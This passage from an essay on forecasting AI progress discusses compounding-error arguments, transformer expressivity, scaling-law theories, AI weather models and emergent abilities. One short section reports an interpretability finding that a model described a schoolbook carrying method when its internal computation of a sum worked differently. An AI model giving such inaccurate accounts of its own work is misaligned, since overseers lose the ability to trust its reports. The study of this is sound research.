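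But the formula alone sets no limit. If developers cut e to a tenth of its value, the model can write about ten times as much with the same reliability. To predict a limit, LeCun also needs a reason why e will stay too high. His reason, given on the Lex Fridman Podcast, is that training might cover 80% of the questions people ask, but those questions are a tiny fraction of all possible prompts, and a model will produce nonsense on prompts unlike any it has seen.

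In the same interview LeCun called independence "a very strong assumption". The formula also assumes that a model never corrects a mistake, and Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, treats the two assumptions together as what needs testing. Suppose a model goes wrong with probability 0.01 at each step but, once wrong, recovers with probability 0.1 at each later step. The chance that it is on track then settles at 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.01), or about 91%, however long the answer becomes. A commenter on *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* observed that models that write out their reasoning sometimes reach a wrong answer and then revise it, so the probability of error can fall as the text gets longer.

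Dependence between errors can also make later mistakes more likely, because earlier ones stay in the text that the model reads before each new step. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) describes this with an error rate e that grows by a constant factor c at each step. If e starts at 1% and c is 1.01, e reaches 2.7% by step 100. The paper offers the formula as an intuition and does not estimate c from data.

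Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, propose that only a few key tokens, such as factual claims and logical connectives, carry most of the risk:

P ≈ (1 − e_key)^k × (1 − e_non)^(n−k)

Here k is the number of key tokens among n, and e_key and e_non are the error rates for key tokens and for the rest. If e_key is 0.01 and e_non is negligible, a text of 1,000 tokens with 20 key ones is right 82% of the time. But Arbuzov and colleagues cite evidence that roughly 9% of tokens in natural text are key. If that share held at every length, reliability would still decay exponentially, to 40% at 1,000 tokens and 0.01% at 10,000. The decay is gentler only if k grows more slowly than the text, which they put forward as a hypothesis.

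Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that small errors in attention, the mechanism by which a transformer draws on earlier text, add up until they cross a threshold and the model picks a wrong token. Their formula relates accuracy to task complexity through two numbers, a noise rate and a count of plausible wrong tokens. It closely matched the accuracy of Gemini 2.5 and DeepSeek R1 on a variety of long, repetitive tasks, with deviations in some. On this account, a model that fails at long arithmetic may be using the right procedure with a little noise, rather than lacking the ability to reason. This diagnosis is more hopeful because Raju and Netrapalli also wrote prompts that reduced the error rate.

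### What a transformer can compute in one pass

Computer scientists have proved some limits on what transformers can compute. A transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers, each of which handles all positions in parallel, so a longer input adds parallel work but no extra layers. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that one pass through the layers can solve only problems in a class called TC⁰. A problem is in this class if circuits of a fixed depth can solve it at any input length, using a number of gates that grows at most polynomially with that length. Each gate counts its active inputs and compares the total with a threshold. If certain standard conjectures in complexity theory are true, one pass cannot reliably solve large systems of linear equations or decide whether a long list of logical conditions can all hold at once.

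A simpler example is working out where each of five cups ends up after a list of shuffles. The obvious method is to carry out the shuffles in order, but a model with a fixed number of layers can perform only a fixed number of consecutive operations. If the conjectures are right, no shortcut works for lists of every length.

Merrill and Sabharwal set out the theorem's limits. The theorem concerns exact solutions for sufficiently long inputs, so a model may solve short cases easily. It also assumes that the model answers at once, so it doesn't cover models that take their own earlier output as input.

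The model can write down the cups' positions after the first shuffle, read them back, apply the second shuffle and continue, so it gets a new pass for each step. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) worked out how much this adds in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*. For an input of length n, writing a number of steps proportional to log n adds little. Writing a number proportional to n is enough to track the cups and to carry out any other procedure that needs only a fixed amount of memory. If the number of steps can grow as any fixed power of n, the transformer can solve exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time.

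These results show that suitable weights exist in a slightly idealised transformer, but not whether training will find them. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (August 2026) still described relating such theorems to trained models as a central challenge.

*Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) took up part of that challenge by training small transformers on a mathematical version of the cups problem with 60 possible answers. Models that wrote out the running result were right at every length tested. When the researchers erased the written steps and asked for the answer, accuracy fell to chance. Models that had never learned to write steps did well on short lists but failed on long ones, and those with more layers could handle longer lists before failing.

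The researchers then erased the reasoning that open models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters had written for competition-style mathematics problems, and accuracy dropped by 52 to 82 percentage points. Shuffling the sentences did no harm, but shuffling the individual tokens did as much harm as erasing everything. This shows that the models relied on what they had written, but not that one pass could never solve the problems. Nobody knows the one-pass limit for these problems, and a model that usually writes out its steps may fall short of that limit without them.

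A critic who had argued in 2022 that transformers could not track the cups would have been right about a single pass, but the same network can track them when it can write out intermediate steps.

### One objective, many algorithms

The informal arguments mostly start from the training objective, which is a weaker basis than the architecture, where the proofs start. "The statistical regularities of text" might mean which words tend to follow which, or it might mean anything that helps to predict text, including arithmetic. Hardly any text contains the sum 3,847 + 2,915, so a network that can add will predict the next token better than one that has only memorised sums.

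Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer to add numbers that wrap around at 113, as hours on a clock wrap around at 12. It soon gave the right answer for every training example but failed on sums it had not seen, as it would if it had memorised the examples. Much later in the same run, it began to answer nearly all the unseen sums correctly. The researchers found that it had learned to represent numbers as angles and add them by rotation, which takes care of the wrapping. The objective and the data were the same throughout, so an observer could not have told from them alone which algorithm the network would use.

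This was a tiny network with one task, and it proves only that prediction can produce a general algorithm. The earlier experiments on planetary orbits show that prediction can also fail to produce one, and that the outcome may depend on details such as how the network receives its coordinates.

A related objection is that "just pattern-matching" has no agreed meaning. In the narrow sense of retrieving stored text, it implies that a model will fail on anything new, but the network that Nanda and colleagues studied is a counterexample. The phrase can also mean computing any function learned from data, which is true of every language model and so doesn't rule out any ability. Critics sometimes defend the phrase in this broad sense but draw conclusions that follow only from the narrow one.

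The phrase can also mix levels of description. A chess program only switches transistors on and off. That description is complete at one level, but nobody can infer from it that the program will lose, because that depends on which moves the switching produces. Similarly, "it only predicts the next token" describes what a language model outputs, but not what it computes to produce that output.

### Evidence from inside the models

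In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, interpretability researchers Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced computations inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku. They gave it the first line of a couplet, which ended in "grab it". Features associated with "rabbit" became active before the model wrote the second line, and that line ended in "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed those features, the model wrote a line ending in "habit" instead. The model had therefore chosen the last word in advance and written the line to lead to it, although it produced its output one token at a time.

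Researchers also traced how a model added 36 and 59. One set of features estimated the rough size of the answer, while another computed its last digit, 5, from the 6 and the 9. Together these produced 95. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Its explanation reflected what it had read about addition rather than how it had computed the answer.

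Other studies of arithmetic, in smaller models, describe it differently. Optimists can cite *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025), which found that the models arrange numbers along a helix and add by rotation, similar to the method in Nanda's network. Sceptics can cite *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024), which found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as an answer within a certain range, and called the result a "bag of heuristics".

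This work refutes the claim that language models contain nothing but stored phrases, but it shows much less about their limits. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gives a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they try. Planning one line of verse is also much simpler than planning a month of work, and a model may not add twenty-digit numbers using the mechanism found for two-digit ones.

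### The sceptics' answer

Sceptics can reply that the systems have changed. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (May 2026), Marcus argues that much of the recent advance probably comes from symbolic tools, such as code interpreters, verification and harnesses, and less from bigger models. He thinks this vindicates his long-standing view that neural networks need to be combined with symbolic methods.

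This argument has some merit. When a model writes a program and an interpreter runs it, the interpreter does the exact calculation, so the success is weak evidence that the network can follow rules. Harnesses can also change scores a lot, as the two ARC-AGI-3 results for GPT-6 Astra showed. But Marcus doesn't measure how much each ingredient contributes. Verification is an outside aid when it happens as the model answers, but verification during reinforcement learning changes the weights, so the model keeps the benefit without the checker.

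The reply also narrows the sceptic's prediction. An employer who wants working software doesn't mind whether the network or the interpreter did the arithmetic. If language models with tools can do a job, a proof that they could not have done it unaided is irrelevant to forecasts about that job. Marcus's argument is still relevant to forecasts because he expects the new techniques to work best in areas like coding and mathematics, where formal verification applies, so progress should be slower where answers can't be checked automatically.

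### Predictions that could fail

An argument from how language models work is useful to a forecaster only if some result would count against it. LeCun's remarks on planning show how easily an argument can fail this test. On the Lex Fridman Podcast, he said that language models cannot plan for situations they have never encountered, but also that a model could plan a trip from New York to Paris if it had been trained to. Unless someone determines in advance what the training covered, he can attribute any success to training. The table lists a system, a task and a result that would count against each argument. Most of these versions are more specific than what the critics wrote.

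| Argument | System | Task | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bender and Koller on meaning | A model trained only to predict text | Sums in words that do not occur in its training text | Mostly correct answers |
| Marcus on rules | A neural network without outside tools | Applying a rule to inputs with a feature that never varied in training | Accuracy as high as on familiar inputs |
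| Chomsky, Roberts and Watumull on explanation | A language model trained from scratch | Learning artificial languages whose rules no human language uses | Much slower learning than for human languages |
| Chollet on new skills | A model with no training on the type of puzzle | Puzzles with new rules and a few examples each | Success rates like those of people who see the same examples |
| LeCun on compounding errors | A model that writes one token at a time | Longer and longer tasks with steps of equal difficulty | Success that falls much more slowly than (1 − e)^n, with e measured on short tasks |
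| Merrill and Sabharwal on one pass | A fixed transformer that answers at once | Tracking five cups through ever longer lists of shuffles | Perfect accuracy at every length |

The last row is the only one where success would overturn a conjecture in complexity theory as well as a view about AI. Experimenters can only test whether accuracy collapses within the lengths they try.

In May 2026, Marcus predicted that Claude Mythos, then Anthropic's newest model, would score under 20%, and perhaps under 10%, on the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark of online jobs. A higher score would prove him wrong about that model, but a lower one would not show that it failed because it lacked a symbolic component. Testing that explanation would require running the same model on the same jobs with and without its tools.

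## The case for needing a theory before predicting

Some people distrust both extrapolated trends and arguments from mechanism. They think a fitted curve can be trusted only while the process behind it stays the same, and that nobody yet has a theory of language models that could predict when that process will change. On this view, scaling laws work well but don't show where they will stop working, as was true of Kepler's laws before Newton explained them.

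### What a line on a graph leaves out

Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who argue that superhuman AI built with current methods would kill everyone, make this case briefly in *Can we use past progress to extrapolate when we'll build smarter-than-human AI?*, a companion page to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They accept that a trend line that has been straight for many years often stays straight for another year or two. But people usually want to know what an AI system will be able to do when the line reaches a certain height, and they can't read that off the line.

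Soares and Yudkowsky give the example of perplexity, which is e raised to the power of a model's loss. A perplexity of 7 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among seven equally likely tokens. The formula that Hoffmann and colleagues published gives a perplexity of 6.9 for Chinchilla and 6.1 for a model with a hundred times the compute. A forecaster could calculate the second number years ahead, but the formula doesn't show whether the second model will play better chess. Soares and Yudkowsky think people can only find that out by running the model.

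OpenAI predicted GPT-4's pass rate on programming problems from the results of smaller models, but this method works only when the smaller models already show some of the ability.

A theory would therefore have to show when the line will bend and which abilities come with each height. Soares and Yudkowsky have neither answer, so they decline to predict when superhuman AI will arrive and say that their book keeps to easier predictions. Their own standard applies to those predictions too, because the claim that such a system would kill everyone also goes beyond any data and is only as reliable as the theory behind it.

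### The Lucas critique

Economists had a similar argument in the 1970s. Large economic models fitted to past data were making good short-term forecasts. They included a Phillips curve, a relation in which higher inflation goes with higher output and lower unemployment. Some economists concluded that a government could get a permanent boom by accepting permanently higher inflation. Robert Lucas argued in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976) that the relation would break down if a government tried to exploit it.

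Consider a business that sees the price of its product rise. If customers want more of that product, the business should make more. If all prices are rising together, it should not. The business can't tell which is happening, so it compares the price with the inflation it expected and treats part of any surprise as real demand. In simplified form, Lucas's equation is

output gap = s × (inflation − expected inflation)

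The output gap is the percentage by which production exceeds its normal level, and s is the strength of the response. Suppose s is 0.5 and inflation has averaged 2% for so long that everyone expects it. An economist who plots the past data will find

output gap = 0.5 × inflation − 1

This equation can fit very well. In a year when inflation unexpectedly reaches 4%, output is 1% above normal, as the equation predicts. If the government then decides to hold inflation at 6% permanently, the equation predicts output 2% above normal every year. But businesses come to expect 6% inflation, so the surprise disappears and output returns to normal. The −1 in the fitted equation depended on expected inflation, much as Kepler's number depended on the sun's mass, and the policy changed what people expected. The slope can change too. If policy makes inflation more erratic, businesses attribute more of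 each price rise to general inflation and respond less.

Lucas did not object to short-term forecasting. He observed that forecasters stayed accurate partly by adjusting their equations whenever recent errors ran in one direction. But he denied that this short-term accuracy was evidence about the long run. If an equation's coefficients drift like a random walk, the forecast error can be small for next quarter but grow without limit over longer periods.

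The Lucas critique gives a reason why a statistical relation might break, but not how soon or how badly, and the historical evidence is mixed. In *The Phillips Curve and the Lucas Critique*, Alogoskoufis and Smith used data going back to 1857 for Britain and 1892 for the United States, and found that wage equations shifted when the behaviour of inflation changed. The two major shifts coincided with the end of the classical gold standard in 1914 and the collapse of the Bretton Woods currency system in the late 1960s. But in *The Lucas Critique and the Volcker Deflation*, Blanchard studied the abrupt change in American monetary policy in October 1979 and found little direct effect on the Phillips curve until at least 1982.

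For AI, the critique applies most to trends that depend on people's decisions. The relation between loss and compute is fairly safe from it, because text doesn't change when someone fits a scaling law to it. But progress per year depends on what developers choose to build and how much they spend, and developers study the same charts as forecasters. Chinchilla, for example, had a quarter of Gopher's parameters, so a curve of loss against parameters fitted to the leading models of 2021 would have implied that it was much worse. It was better because its developers had studied the scaling laws and changed how they divided their compute. AI systems that speed up their own development would be a much larger change of the same kind.

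### The quantization model

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed a theory that addresses both gaps. They wanted to explain why average loss falls smoothly as models grow although some abilities seem to appear suddenly. They assume that predicting text takes a great many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta, and that a model either has a given one or lacks it. Well-trained models learn the most useful skills first. Finally, the share of tokens that call for the kth most common skill follows a power law:

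p_k ∝ k^−(α+1)

Suppose that each token calls for one skill, and that a model's loss on the token is b without the skill and a with it. A model that has learned the n most common skills then has an average loss of

L = a + (b − a) × (share of tokens that call for a skill it lacks)

That share is the tail of the power law after the nth term, and it shrinks roughly as n^−α. The loss above the floor a therefore also follows a power law.

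The arithmetic is easiest with α = 1. The most common skill then covers 61% of tokens, the second 15% and the third 7%.

| Skills learned | Tokens that call for a missing skill |
|---|---|
| 10 | 5.8% |
| 20 | 3.0% |
| 40 | 1.5% |
| 80 | 0.8% |

Each time the number of skills doubles, the remaining excess loss roughly halves, so a chart of the average looks smooth. But a researcher who tested only the fiftieth skill would see no progress until the model suddenly had it. Real curves are much flatter than this one. Michaud and colleagues measured α = 0.083 in a family of language models. At that value, doubling the number of skills removes less than 6% of the excess loss, and halving that loss takes about 4,200 times as many skills.

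Two further assumptions connect skills to model size and training data. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a model can learn grows in proportion to its size N, and the excess loss falls as N^(−α). If a model needs a fixed number of examples of a skill to learn it, rarer skills require more data. The rarest skill the model can learn from D training examples then determines the excess loss, which falls as D^(−α/(α+1)).

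The theory thus predicts one exponent from the other, which a fitted curve can't do. The constants from the Chinchilla work allow a rough check. Hoffmann and colleagues published an exponent of 0.34 for parameters, which implies 0.25 for data, close to their published 0.28. The corrected fit by Besiroglu and colleagues has 0.348 for parameters, which implies 0.26 for data, but the fitted value is 0.366. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports the same weakness more generally, finding that the quantization model predicts the exponent for parameters accurately but usually underestimates the one for training steps.

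### Testing for separate skills

Michaud and colleagues first tested their theory on artificial data with 500 subtasks. In each subtask, a small network received 100 random bits and had to compute whether the number of 1s among three particular bits was odd or even. Using only two of the three bits gains a network almost nothing. The frequencies of the subtasks followed a power law, so some came up far more often than others. As the researchers enlarged the networks or gave them more data, the average loss fell smoothly, while the loss on each subtask stayed flat and then dropped. It mostly dropped first on the common subtasks. The proposed mechanism can therefore produce a scaling law, at least in data designed for the purpose.

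The evidence is weaker for real text. Michaud and colleagues measured the loss of seven models of different sizes from the open Pythia family on about ten million tokens. The largest model didn't fit the power law, so they left it out when estimating the exponent. On some tokens, the loss dropped sharply at one model size. More often it improved at several sizes, which the theory can explain if most tokens draw on many skills. The researchers concede that it may be simpler to suppose that learning is gradual at every level. Even the sharp drops could be noise, because the researchers had only one training run at each size.

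They also looked for the skills by taking 10,000 tokens that the smallest model predicted well and grouping those that would adjust its weights in similar ways. One group consisted of tokens that continued a numerical sequence. If the groups correspond to skills, their sizes should fall with rank as a power law with an exponent of −1.08. The measured exponent was −1.24, and the researchers put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more. The result is within the margin of error, but the test is lenient, because the theory's α is only the amount by which the exponent's magnitude exceeds 1. The measurement therefore implies an α of 0.24, while the loss curve gave 0.083.

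If the theory were right, it would help with the gap that Soares and Yudkowsky describe. Michaud and colleagues suggest that one could forecast an ability by estimating how often it would help to predict the training text. On their assumptions, a skill ten times rarer than another takes ten times as much data to learn and about eight times as many parameters. They don't make such a forecast, and it is hard to see how anyone would count the passages that call for project-management skills. Post-training complicates forecasting further, because developers can give a model as much practice as they like at something that rarely occurs in text.

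The quantization model was partly fitted to known facts, because researchers had already observed both smooth loss curves and sudden abilities. Its new predictions have had mixed results so far.

### Other theories of scaling

Arora and Goyal (2023) start from the fact that a piece of text usually calls for several skills at once. They take the scaling law for loss as given and derive how a model's competence at combinations of skills should improve as its loss falls. A thousand skills form about 8 trillion sets of five, and a short passage for each would add up to hundreds of trillions of tokens. A model that can handle sets chosen at random must therefore be combining skills it learned in other combinations. Researchers can test this prediction, which goes beyond the loss curve. But because the theory assumes the scaling law, it can't predict when that law will fail.

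Data-manifold accounts explain the power law without assuming separate skills. One by Sharma and Kaplan, described by Michaud and colleagues, derives it from geometry. The inputs that actually occur fill only a small part of the space of possible inputs, a surface with d dimensions, and a network has to approximate the right answer everywhere on it. Covering a line at intervals of a tenth of its length takes 10 pieces, covering a square takes 100, and covering a d-dimensional cube takes 10^d. With N pieces, the interval shrinks only as N^(−1/d). If the loss falls with the fourth power of the interval, the scaling exponent is 4/d, and an exponent of 0.076 corresponds to about 53 dimensions. Someone could predict the exponent before training anything if they measured d separately, but choosing d to match a known exponent would be another fit.

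One account holds that models learn separate skills, and another that they refine an approximation to a surface. Both were built to explain the same smooth curve, so the curve can't be used to choose between them. But new abilities should arrive at thresholds under the first account, while under the second, abilities should improve gradually.

In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025), networks gradually built up useful internal features while their performance stayed poor, then suddenly mastered the whole task. A forecaster who could detect those features might get some warning before scores improve. *Physics of Skill Learning* proposes a "Domino" model, in which networks learn skills one after another. It predicts equal exponents for parameters and training steps, which is closer to the corrected Chinchilla fit, though the paper doesn't claim that the model fully describes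 scaling. *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units* (2026) surveys findings that language models learn component tasks before the composite tasks that need them. If so, frequency alone doesn't determine the order of learning.

*Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) uses the idea of quanta to revise the Chinchilla formula, in which the gain from enlarging a network is the same however much text it trains on. If size and text jointly limit the number of skills a model can learn, a bigger network gains less when fresh text is scarce. The paper bases a new formula on this, though it notes that the original argument doesn't determine a unique one. The theory does at least identify a condition under which an established curve should be wrong. But it still predicts only loss, and none of these theories can yet be used to work out from a model's loss which jobs it could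 do.

### Orbits without gravity

People who want a theory first also point out that a system can predict almost perfectly without finding the law behind its data. In their clearest example, a transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained on simulated solar systems predicted orbits accurately but got the force of gravity wrong.

The researchers' main test, which they call an inductive bias probe, measures how a trained model generalises from a few examples of a new task. In Newton's mechanics, the masses, relative positions and velocities of the bodies determine how they will move. A model that had learned this should treat two situations alike when those quantities are alike. Vafa and colleagues gave the transformer 100 small new tasks whose answers depended only on those quantities. It often gave similar answers for very different situations and different answers for very similar ones.

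They then gave the model 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and it predicted the rest poorly. Next they tried five samples of solar systems. For one of these, a search for the formula that best matched the model's output returned the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one body's mass, which did not include distance. A comparison model that received the true masses, positions and velocities did much better. The same search recovered Newton's law from that model's answers in every sample, which shows that the search could find the law when a model's answers followed it.

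Networks trained on Othello behaved similarly. Their preferred moves were legal about 90% of the time. But when the researchers trained one to reconstruct the board, it often produced a wrong board with the same legal moves as the real one, because it had learned only as much about the board as its original task required.

Liu and colleagues got a transformer to represent forces by changing its design. They found that the original network had a distorted internal map of space, in which a circular orbit appeared as four blurred clouds of points. This made distances, and therefore gravity, hard to recover. The failure was avoidable, but the network's prediction scores did not reveal it.

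Like the forecaster, the transformer fits past observations and extends them. Its accuracy is no evidence that its predictions would hold if the sun's mass doubled, just as a good fit to past benchmark scores is no evidence about what happens if the causes of progress change. Still, the transformer predicted orbits accurately, even for solar systems that were not in its training data, so someone who only wanted to know where a planet would be next month would not need Newton's laws.

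### Weather forecasts without physics

Weather forecasting is the strongest counterexample to the claim that prediction requires a theory. Forecasters have long used computers to solve the equations that govern the atmosphere, but AI weather models such as GraphCast and Pangu learn from decades of past weather instead. These models consistently match or beat the best physics-based ones on common measures of accuracy over short and medium ranges, according to *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*. They also run at least 10,000 times faster.

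In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested one of these models, FourCastNet, on events unlike any in its training data. A gray swan is a physically possible event so rare that the record contains no example. To create such events artificially, the researchers trained versions of the model on different selections of weather data from 1979 to 2015. One version was trained on all the data. Another was trained without any moment when air pressure in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals, which removed a quarter of the data and roughly all tropical cyclones of Category 3 or above on a five-point scale. A control version lost a quarter of the data at random but kept the strong storms.

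The researchers tested the versions on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023. One was Hurricane Lee, whose winds increased by 140 km/h in a day. The versions trained on strong storms forecast this fairly well, though about a day late, and nearly always forecast a pressure below 970 hectopascals, the study's threshold for Category 5. The version trained without strong storms forecast that Lee would first weaken, and its forecast pressure stayed above 980 hectopascals for all five days. The other storms followed the same pattern. When a forecast started with an already strong cyclone, the version trained without strong storms weakened it towards the intensities in its training data.

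Ordinary checks would not have revealed the problem. All the versions were about equally accurate on global weather and on weaker cyclones, and the one trained without strong storms predicted the paths of the Category 5 cyclones about as well as the full version.

The censored version's training data included plenty of pressures below 988 from storms outside the tropics, but those storms draw their energy from a different process and didn't help it forecast Category 5 cyclones. Strong cyclones from another ocean were more useful. When the researchers removed strong storms only from the western Pacific, the model still forecast that Category 5 cyclones there would intensify, and for 3 of the 13 it did about as well as the full version. The model needed examples of the same process at a similar strength, not just similar pressures.

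Sun and colleagues tested only one AI model, chosen partly because it took little compute to train. They measured how much removing storms from its training data worsened its forecasts, but not how much better a physics-based model would have done. Newer AI systems have since done well on real cyclones. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (2026) evaluated three of them on 178 storms. Two of these, in their operational form, beat a leading physics-based system by a wider margin near cyclones than they did worldwide. WeatherNext Cyclones, described in *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI*, predicts storm tracks more than a day further ahead than the best global models and also beats a specialised physics-based model on intensity. Its developers trained it on a dedicated database of cyclones. Its performance is compatible with Sun and colleagues' result, because they had removed the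 kind of example that such a database supplies.

A fitted predictor can beat a good theory within the range of past data but fail badly outside it, even while it still scores well on the usual tests. A physics-based model can generate a storm stronger than any on record, because its equations apply whether or not such a storm has ever happened. Its forecast may still be inaccurate, but forecasters can check a learned model against it.

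AI forecasters have no equivalent of the equations used to forecast the weather. A curve fitted to past results may still be good enough to predict next year's score on an established benchmark, which is like predicting tomorrow's weather. Human-level AI is more like a storm that nobody has recorded, and people who demand a theory first are right that a curve's past accuracy is little evidence of how well it will predict such a case. But they have no better forecast for an official who has to set a budget this year. The official can still use the curve over a shorter period, with a wider margin of error.

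Farmer and Lafond's method sets that margin using the records of other technologies. The cyclone experiment suggests that borrowed data helps when the same process produced it. Storms from another ocean helped for this reason, whereas storms outside the tropics only reached similar pressures. Nobody has a theory of AI progress good enough to show whether it shares a process with the falling costs of chemicals and solar panels or only follows a similar trend.

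## Whether falling training loss tells which tasks a model will master

Soares and Yudkowsky think the only way to find out what a model can do at a given loss is to run it. Several research teams have tested how far this is true by comparing models' losses with their scores on many tasks. Average scores over dozens of tasks tend to follow the loss fairly well. On a single task, however, models may score no better than chance for a long time and then improve quickly, and on some tasks they get worse as their loss falls.

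### Abilities that appeared suddenly

In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) collected dozens of cases in which small models did no better than guessing and larger ones did much better. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, and argued that nobody could predict such abilities by extrapolating from the results of smaller models. On a test of simple arithmetic, such as adding three-digit numbers, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until they reached 13 billion parameters. On MMLU's exam questions, models with about 10 billion parameters or fewer did no better than guessing, while models with 70 to 280 billion did substantially better.

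Reasoning from how models are built and trained also misled people about Word in Context, a test of whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model scored at chance, and its developers suggested that the network's design or training objective might be responsible. Google's PaLM later beat chance with the same basic design and 540 billion parameters. Extending the flat trend in GPT-3's scores would also have given the wrong forecast.

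The model size at which an ability appears can change. Wei and colleagues noted that smaller models might gain an ability with better training data, and this soon happened. A 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model beat the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on MMLU, as Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) note in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*.

### All-or-nothing scores

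Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, proposed that the jumps came mostly from how researchers scored the answers. If a model's loss on each token of the right answer is L, it gives each of those tokens a probability of p = e^(−L). LeCun's formula for compounding errors, which assumes that errors are independent, then gives the chance that all n tokens of the answer are right:

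accuracy = p^n = e^(−nL)

For an answer of 30 tokens, the results are:

| Probability of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance that all 30 are right |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 6 | 0.1% |
| 90% | 3 | 4% |
| 95% | 1.5 | 21% |
| 99% | 0.3 | 74% |
| 99.9% | 0.03 | 97% |

If each row is a larger model than the one above, a researcher who counts wrong tokens will see progress from the start, while one who accepts only perfect answers will see almost none until the second row, and then a rapid rise. A short test makes the rise look even sharper. The model in the top row gets about one answer in 800 right, so it will probably score zero on a test of 100 questions and seem to lack the ability.

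Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo checked this on GPT-3 models doing two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy rose abruptly with size, but when they counted the wrong tokens in the same answers, the improvement was smooth. When they asked many more questions, even the smallest models beat chance. They also examined BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, and found that over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed there occurred under just two scoring rules. One requires the whole answer to match exactly, and the other gives a multiple-choice answer either 1 or 0. (The figure is less striking than it sounds, because these are also very common ways to mark a test.)

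This explanation shows how steady improvement can produce a sudden rise in scores, but not that anyone could have predicted the rise. On six BIG-Bench tasks, Wei and colleagues had already found that the loss on the correct answers fell while scores stayed near chance, but they pointed out that this does not reveal the model size at which scores will rise sharply. To calculate that size from the formula, a forecaster needs to know how the loss on those particular answers will fall, how many tokens have to be right, and how far errors depend on one another. That may be feasible for a four-digit sum, but it is much harder for a computer program, which can be correct in many ways.

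People also often care about the all-or-nothing result, since a program with one wrong character may not run. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) argues that it is unclear whether anyone can predict that result from a smoother measure, and that researchers who find the smooth measure only after seeing the jump may be showing hindsight bias. *Agentic Large Language Models* still describes the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested.

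Du and colleagues trained more than 30 models, with 300 million to 32 billion parameters, on the same mixture of English and Chinese text and tested them on 12 tasks. Models with the same loss got about the same scores, whatever their size. This is good evidence that loss predicts abilities, at least when the training text and network design stay the same. On eight of the tasks, scores rose steadily as loss fell. On the other four, which were MMLU, a similar Chinese exam, and mathematical word problems in both languages, scores stayed at chance until loss fell to about 2.2 and then rose. On the two exams, the threshold remained when the researchers measured the probability of the right answer instead of accuracy.

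The 28 of these models trained on 500 billion tokens or fewer all stayed close to chance on the four harder tasks. From those results alone, someone could have predicted that the loss would keep falling, but not that scores on these tasks would start to improve once it fell below 2.2.

### Why multiple-choice scores are hard to predict

*Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) looks for the step in calculating test scores at which predictability disappears. Training loss is an average over a huge amount of text, whereas each mark on a test depends on one question. To mark a multiple-choice question, the evaluator takes the probability the model gives to each listed answer and rescales these probabilities to add up to 100%. The model gets the mark if the right answer has the highest probability.

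Here is an invented example with the question "What is the capital of Australia?" and four possible answers.

| | Smaller model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra (right) | 10% | 30% |
| Sydney | 5% | 40% |
| Melbourne | 3% | 3% |
| Perth | 2% | 2% |
| All other text | 80% | 25% |
| Loss on the right answer | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Canberra's share of the four options | 50% | 40% |
| Mark | 1 | 0 |

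The larger model has learned that the name of a well-known Australian city belongs here, so it gives more probability to both Canberra and Sydney. Its loss on the right answer has almost halved, but it now gets the question wrong. Someone who predicted only the probability of the right answer would have expected it to do better.

Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues measured this effect in five families of models on twelve benchmarks. One was ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions unrelated to ARC-AGI. For about 90% of its questions, the log-probability of the right answer had a correlation above 0.75 with training compute. When the researchers rescaled the probabilities to add up to 1 across the listed options, that share fell to about 40%. Scoring each answer as right (1) or wrong (0) weakened the correlation further. The Brier score, which sums the squared errors in the probabilities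 of all the options, did not restore it, because it also depends on the probabilities of the wrong answers.

Averaging over many questions doesn't solve the problem. Random errors tend to cancel in an average, but here the effect of a change depends on which options are close to having the highest probability. If some probability moves from Sydney to Melbourne, whether the mark changes depends on how close each city's probability was to Canberra's. A forecaster would therefore have to predict the probability of every wrong option on every question. This may be possible, because the probabilities of right and wrong options tend to rise together as compute grows. But among questions where models gave the right answer the same probability, the probability of the wrong options varied by several orders of magnitude.

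OpenAI did not face this difficulty when it predicted GPT-4's scores on HumanEval, a programming benchmark, because HumanEval does not give models a list of plausible wrong answers. Multiple-choice benchmarks may therefore make abilities look less predictable than they are.

### How many tasks improve smoothly

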